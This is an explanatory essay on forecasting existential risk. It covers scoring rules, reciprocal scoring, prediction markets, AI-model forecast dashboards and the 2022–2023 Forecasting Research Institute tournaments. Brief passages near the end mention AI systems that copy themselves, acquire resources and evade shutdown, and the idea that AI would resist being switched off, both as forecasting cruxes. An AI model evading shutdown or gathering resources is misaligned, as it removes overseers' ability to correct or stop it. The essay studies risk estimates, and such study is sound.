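Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people handle small probabilities badly. Morris and the institute (2023) explain in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. Asking people for the probability of extinction may therefore raise their estimates.

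Offering only a few broad categories, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", wouldn't help. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that geopolitical forecasters could distinguish small differences in probability, and that precision improved accuracy most for very rare events.

A better option may be to ask for comparisons, for example whether extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than a given person dying from lightning. Few people can say whether a risk is 0.001% or 0.0001%, but more may be able to rank it against a familiar one. The 2022 experiment gives reason for caution, because the comparison can itself become an anchor. Using several comparisons and varying their order between respondents would at least reveal any anchoring.

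A commenter on Morris's post suggests that forecasters first choose an order of magnitude for the risk, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down within that range. The commenter also suggests showing forecasters what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for natural pandemics is implying that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk. Few people would accept that once they saw it, since most forecasters consider engineered diseases more dangerous.

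Scope neglect is a reason to ask forecasters about more thresholds. The tournament had none between global catastrophe and extinction. Another commenter on the post suspects that many people who answered the extinction question were picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population. With a population of 8 billion, that leaves between 80 million and 800,000 survivors, at least 160 times the most that would count as extinction. Asking separately about 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on surviving would force forecasters to consider each further step, but it would also introduce the problems of multiplying many estimates.

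*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expressing chances below 1% as frequencies, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number. Using the same denominator for every risk avoids this. For example, the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 are 3,800 in a million for AI and 740 in a million for nuclear war. But frequencies can be hard to use when the event is rare. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes doctors who struggled to picture 100 patients with a particular form of an uncommon cancer. Picturing a million possible centuries is harder still, and nobody has seen a case of human extinction.

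None of these methods can be tested on extinction itself, so Morris proposes checking whether forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and building simulated worlds in which the true probabilities are known. The results would matter for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.000001% from 0.001%, governments should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. A commenter replies that the errors are probably mostly overestimates, since people who should say 0.000001% will often say 0.001%, but rarely the reverse. If so, raising every tiny estimate would correct for a mistake that forecasters seldom make.

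## Forecasting platforms and the scoring of forecasts that cannot be checked

Forecasters get better at ordinary questions partly because they soon learn how accurate they were. A forecast of the probability of extinction by 2100 cannot be scored for 74 years, and nobody will be alive to score it if extinction happens.

The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but after an extinction no one could penalize a forecaster for having missed it. If a forecaster believes the risk is p and states q, the expected penalty is therefore only (1 − p)q², the part that applies if humanity survives. This is lowest when q = 0, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would say zero whatever they believed.

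### Scoring at low probabilities

Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors mostly avoid this problem, but the Brier score still barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If one person gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen, their scores differ by only 0.000099. On an ordinary question, moving from 60% to 61% for something that then happens improves the score by 0.0079, about 80 times as much. Forecasters who want to climb a leaderboard therefore have more reason to work on ordinary questions, such as elections, than on catastrophes.

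Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic score instead. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Score and forecast | Penalty if nothing happens | Penalty if the catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| Brier, 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| Logarithmic, 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.9 |
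| Logarithmic, 1% | 0.010 | 4.6 |

If the true risk of a catastrophe is 1%, forecasting 0.1% adds 0.00008 to the expected Brier penalty, less than a hundredth of what forecasting a 60% chance of heads adds for a fair coin. Under the logarithmic score, the same underestimate adds about 70% as much as the coin error. But all of that added penalty comes from the one case in a hundred where the catastrophe happens. If no catastrophe happens, it takes about 330 independent questions of this kind before the likelihood ratio favours the 0.1% forecast over a 1% forecast by 20 to 1.

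The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, while the Brier score gives a finite penalty from which a forecaster can recover.

Some scholars want to penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because missing a real danger is the worse error. This would reward exaggeration. If the Brier penalty for a missed catastrophe were ten times as large, someone who believed the risk was 1% would get the best expected score by reporting about 9%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would keep the scoring neutral and let decision-makers account for the stakes afterwards. That seems better, since readers otherwise couldn't tell whether a forecast was sincere or exaggerated as a warning.

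### Predicting the other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters by how well they predict the forecasts of other accurate forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The organisers can calculate the scores as soon as both teams have answered, even for a question about 2100.

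The idea is that the best way to predict a team of careful people who report what they find is to look for the true answer. But other strategies can also work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable because nobody gains by changing theirs alone.

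Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the serious work and that the others know somebody will. They also assume that everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. This second assumption is doubtful for existential risk. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his argument about AI considered the same six premises, but he put the risk above 10% and they put it at 1%.

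Karger and colleagues tested the method in two studies. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for a good Brier score, a second group could win $100 for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win the same prizes by lottery. The researchers measured errors in standard deviations from the control group's average.

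| Group | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 |
| Brier score | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as the Brier score on people's central estimates, and clearly better than no incentive. It did slightly worse on a measure that also used their estimates of the range. However, participants were trying to match superforecasters who were themselves competing to predict what would really happen, and no such panel exists for forecasts of extinction.

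The other study was closer to the intended use, because nobody can observe what an untried policy would have done. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating US Covid deaths as things stood, under 11 policies and under two combinations of policies. The teams ranked the options for 2020 in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They agreed that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000.

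Later research supports parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. The forecasters also badly underestimated deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and almost three times that many people had died by the end of September.

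### Agreement and truth

A forecaster who wants the prize needs to know what the other team will say, and the truth matters only if it helps with that. In Karger and colleagues' formal model, forecasters also care about being right for its own sake. If they give weight α to the truth and π to the prize, the best forecast is

f = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

The model assumes that each forecaster has one unbiased piece of evidence and knows nothing else about the others. A forecaster's own estimate is then also the best guess at everyone else's, so forecasters do best by reporting it honestly. But people who study existential risk have read each other's estimates. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to average 1%, and cares four times as much about winning the prize as about reporting the truth. The forecaster's best answer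 is then 2.8%. The others have the same reason to stay near 1%, so the method can preserve a shared mistake.

There is some evidence that forecasters misreport their beliefs, but only slightly. Of 19 participants who completed a survey after the Covid study, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes given a number that differed from their true belief, by about 15% on average.

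A forecaster scored against another team's median may also do best to ignore an important report that no one else has read, because that median won't reflect it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, which are more likely to include someone who finds the report. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

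Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They want reciprocal scoring to supplement ordinary scores. When an event will eventually be observable, forecasters would predict both the event and the other team's answer. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions.

### Questions that resolve sooner

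Organisers can also ask about early warning signs. In a good set, each sign is strongly connected to the eventual catastrophe but only weakly connected to the others, so that they don't all measure the same thing. Choosing them is difficult because there are no past extinctions from which to learn which signs matter.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's forecast of extinction by 2100, although the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'.

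Conditional questions make the connection explicit. Let X be an AI catastrophe by 2070 and A some event that people will be able to check by 2030. Three forecasters put the probability of X at 8%, 10% and 12% if A happens, and at 1%, 2% and 3% if it doesn't. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would measure how informative A is with

Evidence ratio = |mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not A)| / average standard deviation within the two groups of answers

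A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Here the means are 10% and 2% and the standard deviations are 2 and 1 percentage points, so the ratio is 8/1.5, or 5.3. For a question such as who wins the baseball World Series, the ratio would be about zero.

A high ratio isn't enough, because A may be too unlikely to be worth watching for. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change estimates of extinction risk, but forecasters will almost certainly learn only that it didn't happen. A naval clash in the South China Sea is far more likely but would barely change the estimates. The best questions ask about events that fall between these two in both likelihood and effect on the estimates.

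If the average forecaster gives A a 25% chance, the present probability of X must be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. In 2030, it should move to 10% if A has happened and 2% if it hasn't. Anyone can check whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would, although that tests their consistency and not whether 10% was right. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the approach on the debate about AI risk, asking experts to link several such questions into a branching diagram.

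Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about causes. Suppose forecasters expect more deaths if governments sign a strict AI treaty than if they don't. The forecasters may still think that treaties save lives, but expect governments to sign one only after a terrifying accident. Karger and colleagues faced the same problem in their Covid study, because mask mandates are most likely when an epidemic is already bad. The researchers told forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately and that nothing else changed.

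### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and combines the answers into a community estimate. Users compete mostly for points and reputation, although some tournaments offer cash. According to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, Metaculus forecasters in 2024 gave a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 20% chance of a third world war by 2050. Metaculus forecasters also gave about a 0.5% chance of a biological catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people. Their AI estimate was about half the 2022 figure.

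Metaculus uses a logarithmic score and compares users with one another, which helps with small probabilities. But a user who forecasts an event in 2100 will get no points for decades, so they have little reason to come back and revise the forecast. On extinction, a user who wanted only points would enter the lowest probability the site accepts. The community estimate is useful only because many people ignore these incentives and enter the probability they believe.

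Prediction markets make some of these problems worse because traders bet money. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless however likely extinction is, because nobody could collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives to 2100 is worth the same as a safe bond that pays $1 in 2100, because the bond's owner couldn't spend the money if humanity had gone extinct. Comparing the two prices would therefore suggest no risk of extinction, whether the true risk was 0.01% or 50%.

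Prediction markets can easily overprice disasters that would leave a working market behind. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AI kills a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050 trades at 20 cents. A trader who is certain this won't happen can buy the other side for 80 cents and collect $1 in 24 years, a return of 0.9% a year. A bond paying 4% a year would turn the same 80 cents into $2.05. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, betting against the disaster beats the bond only if the contract costs more than about 61 cents. Buyers who expect the disaster may also doubt that anyone would pay them after it, which pushes the price down, so a price of 20 cents is weak evidence for a 20% risk.

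Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer polls of forecasters to prediction markets for existential risk. They cite research showing that polls tend to be more accurate on questions that take months or years to resolve, and they think polls are better at identifying skilled people.

### Samotsvety's ten-year estimates

In 2024, seven Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance that various disasters would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. A million people is about 0.012% of humanity, and the 2022 tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe was about 800 times as many deaths. Samotsvety treats such disasters as possible precursors of existential risk.

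| Cause | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War of any kind | 23% | 18–40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15–30% |
| World war | 12% | 5–40% |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% |
| Volcanic eruption | 1% | 0.2–2% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | None given |

The group's detailed discussion has slightly higher figures, 25% for war and 15% for world war. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some disasters more than once. For example, an AI-designed weapon used in a world war would belong to three rows.

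For its pandemic estimate, Samotsvety started from a base rate of four qualifying pandemics in the past century, including HIV/AIDS and Covid, which gives 1 − 0.96^10, or 34%, for a decade. Most of the forecasters gave lower estimates, citing antibiotics, better treatments and the lessons of Covid. No base rate exists for AI, and six forecasters gave estimates of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined these using the geometric mean of odds, which gave 9.7%, compared with 17% for the arithmetic mean.

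These estimates are unusually testable because in 2034 everyone will know which of the disasters happened. Some of the forecasters consulted Metaculus before answering, so the two sources are not independent.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It takes the median of four of the most capable, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model does its own research on the web and gives a short rationale, and that the process runs every week. These are the medians at launch for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

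| Horizon | Caused by AI | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is three times that of the institute's human expert panel. The medians imply an annual risk from AI of about 0.3% between 2030 and 2050, and half that afterwards.

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two estimates must both be at least 4.5%, which means three of the four roughly agree. This agreement shouldn't add much confidence, because the models come from only two companies, were trained on much of the same text, and can find the same published estimates by Ord and others when they search.

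The institute also had each model assume that AI capabilities in six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This raised the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

### Whether skill on short questions carries over

The case for taking these numbers seriously rests on the models' record on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters on economic and other data series and on questions from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on the platform questions.

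Metaculus runs a separate contest between bots and its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says he no longer thinks human judgement gives people a decisive advantage. de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, and describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. In half an hour, he says, a model can do research that would take him a week.

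Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, and the superforecasters worked mostly alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as it ages, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cites the large lead held by Metaculus's professional forecasters, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

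A more serious objection for existential risk is that models may copy market prices. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten those prices by August 2026, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Results without market prices were less impressive, at least in 2025. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 harder questions. Averaging its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so the system was adding information that the prices lacked. For human extinction, there is no trustworthy market price for a model to copy or improve on.

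Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the best superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts with the computer strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

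Both people and models have been particularly poor at forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same error across 18 months of forecasts, with the largest errors among superforecasters and the public. If the models behind the dashboard also underestimate progress, their risk estimates for 2030 and 2050 are probably too low, because their own forecasts put the risk higher if progress is faster.

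Some practices that help win short-range contests may also be harmful here. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, among the winning bots of autumn 2025, limiting extreme probabilities was the practice most strongly associated with a better result. A bot that never goes below 1% loses almost nothing on ordinary questions, but it can't forecast a risk of 0.01%. The dashboard's models gave 0.01% for an AI catastrophe within a year, so they apparently have no such limit. By the earlier calculation, showing that they can distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk would take about 3,300 resolved questions without a disaster.

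The dashboard also covers smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage from AI-related incidents. Some of those forecasts should be checkable within a few years. However, cyberattacks could reach the damage threshold without killing anyone, so a model that predicts them well could still be wrong about what would kill a tenth of humanity.

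## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters and domain experts together from June to October 2022 and paid them to persuade each other. The organizers used a notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, to recruit people willing to work in teams on explanations that would move others' forecasts in the right direction.

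Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Hadshar reverses these two numbers, but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes how the organisers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again. The tournament had 59 questions, many with several dates, and each team wrote a summary of its main arguments. Participants could earn money for accuracy on the earlier dates, for predicting other forecasters' answers on dates after 2030 (reciprocal scoring), and for writing rationales that improved other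 people's forecasts.

### What the two groups expected

These are the medians for 2100. Most come from Hadshar, but the experts' figure for nuclear extinction comes from a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
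| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | – | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – |

The pathogen figures are weaker than the rest because nobody debated them. The tournament's funders worried that discussing pathogen attacks could spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked these questions only in a one-off survey afterwards. The experts' AI figures are the median forecasts of about 30 AI specialists, while their figures for all causes include every kind of expert.

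Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The institute reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the ratios between their median estimates for extinction were nearly the same, with the experts' median 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so part of the disagreement probably has little to do with AI.

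The groups agreed much more about how to allocate resources. Before and after the tournament, they said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would spend $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these dangers. AI got the largest share in 11 of the 12 sets of answers. The exception was the $50 billion question after the tournament, where the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk.

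### Disagreement within the groups

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their estimates for 2030 varied even more, spanning about ten orders of magnitude.

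Measuring a disagreement in orders of magnitude can make it look more important than it is. Estimates of one in a billion and one in 10,000 differ by a factor of 100,000, but people who give either are almost sure that AI won't cause extinction. Two people who say 1% and 50% differ only by a factor of 50, but would probably want very different policies. People handle very small probabilities badly, so much of the spread among the lowest estimates may also be noise.

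A commenter on the institute's announcement notes that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk is narrow, with an upper end only twice the lower end. This interval describes how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters. It doesn't measure how sure any of them were or how close the median is to the truth.

### Why few people changed their minds

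After four months of discussion, the groups' estimates differed about as much as before. The institute reports that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, despite the money offered.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Their team had a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, whose notes looked hastily written. Another participant had never changed their mind in a comment thread and wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn.

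The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before the tournament, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant who was worried about AI admitted that in 2022 they had been unprepared to explain to intelligent sceptics why recent progress was more than hype.

The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In the team summaries that Hadshar collected, those who doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon cited the poor record of past forecasts about it, while those who expected it sooner noted that recent progress had been faster than forecasters predicted. Some thought regulators would keep AI out of critical systems because the risk was obvious, but others expected people to give AI control because it would be much more efficient.

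People who reason well can still disagree if they start from different probabilities. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.01% because nothing has ever wiped out humanity, and an expert starts at 10% because the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species extinct. Both then hear an argument that they agree should triple the odds. The sceptic moves to 0.03% and the expert to 25%, so the gap grows from about 10 percentage points to about 25. To resolve their disagreement, they would have to argue about which reference class humanity's situation belongs to, because their starting points depend on it.

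Each side also had a reason to discount the other's expertise. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years, few of which concerned technology. Experts know the technology but may have chosen their field because it already worried them. The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. In the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. This is weak support for the sceptics because the group included only five experts. Superforecasters also predicted others' answers better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom have spent years discussing forecasts together.

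The organisers offer a different explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence like ideal Bayesians, but makes more sense if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they wouldn't soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other forecasters were.

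The second finding suggests bias, since these people were wrong about something the organisers could check. The first is weaker evidence, because even an unbiased person who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Both findings concern the worried side, so they are little evidence of whether the sceptics were any more open-minded.

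### A second attempt in 2023

In April and May 2023 the institute ran another study with fewer people and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

There were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were researchers in AI safety and others who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, neither group's median represents experts or superforecasters in general.

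The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended sessions with specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either extinction or any collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over a large, rich population wouldn't count.

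| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

Even the small movement in these medians had little to do with persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and policymakers were starting to take the danger seriously. Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

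Dozens of hours of moderated argument did little to bring the two sides together, which counts against thin engagement as the main explanation for the disagreement in 2022. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments. Concerned participants listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of things that would have to go wrong. Sceptics listed instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. There is also no evidence against it, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer.

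The two groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median probability was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, so the disagreement isn't about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### Looking for evidence that would settle it

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that people could check by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate for 2100. Participants spent about ten minutes per question on 33 of the best, and about an hour per question on four that were developed in more detail.

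Rosenberg and colleagues rate each crux by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty:

Value of information = H(u) − [c × H(u₁) + (1 − c) × H(u₀)]

Here u is the forecaster's present probability of an AI catastrophe, c is the probability of the crux event, and u₁ and u₀ are the probabilities of catastrophe if the event does or doesn't happen. H measures uncertainty:

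H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H(u) is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of H(u), which is the most any question could remove, so a question's value can also be given as a percentage of H(u).

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28% if they do and fall to 15.7% if they don't. This question is worth about 2% of a crystal ball to her, which would place it among the concerned group's best questions. Rosenberg and colleagues also identified the most informative question for each participant, and the median value of these was 5% of a crystal ball in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

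The table shows the medians for some of the questions. The last two columns give each group's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if the event happens.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
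| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |

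Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that answering the first question would narrow the disagreement most, reducing the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. If evaluators found such abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. The sceptics also thought such a finding was very unlikely, so they expected to learn little from the question.

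Someone with a very low estimate can't consistently expect to change it much. A sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because a 20% chance would already imply a risk of at least 0.2%. The shortage of good cruxes was therefore partly a result of the sceptics' low starting estimates.

The 5% applies to a single question. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, which might close more of the gap. Some of the individual answers are also unreliable. If AI caused two incidents with increasing numbers of deaths by 2030, the concerned group's median for a catastrophe would be 37% according to their ten-minute forecasts, but 17% according to the longer ones. The first figure implies that such incidents would be a bad sign, and the second that they would be a good one, perhaps because they would frighten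 governments into acting. With only 11 people in a group, a few changed answers can produce a difference like this.

Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned participants. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change if alignment researchers became less worried, though this is partly because it was already only 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to be treating their peers' opinions as evidence than simply following the group. Either way, the two groups trust different people, so evidence that persuades the people one group trusts may not persuade the other group.

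Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant on each side would not have changed their estimate of the risk after learning whether the US economy grew by 4% a year, whether AI became a partisan issue, or whether the government required safety tests. The two groups disagreed sharply about how likely the tests were, but neither thought the tests would make much difference to the risk.

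### A disagreement about dates

The two groups disagree partly about when AI will become dangerous. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

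The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Very bad outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. If the annual risk were constant, the sceptics' 30% would imply about a 2.7% chance by 2100, more than 20 times their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe. The two estimates could be consistent if the sceptics expect most of the danger to come after 2100, or if they think the outcomes short of extinction are much more likely than extinction. The questions differed in both the period and the outcomes they covered, so the study can't show which difference matters more.

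The survey after the 2022 tournament has a similar pattern, and there the outcome was extinction throughout. These medians come from the participants who answered that survey:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if it arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

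The experts' estimate is nine times the superforecasters' in the first row, six times in the second and just over twice in the third. Assuming the technology arrives therefore reduces the disagreement a little, and allowing another century reduces it much more.

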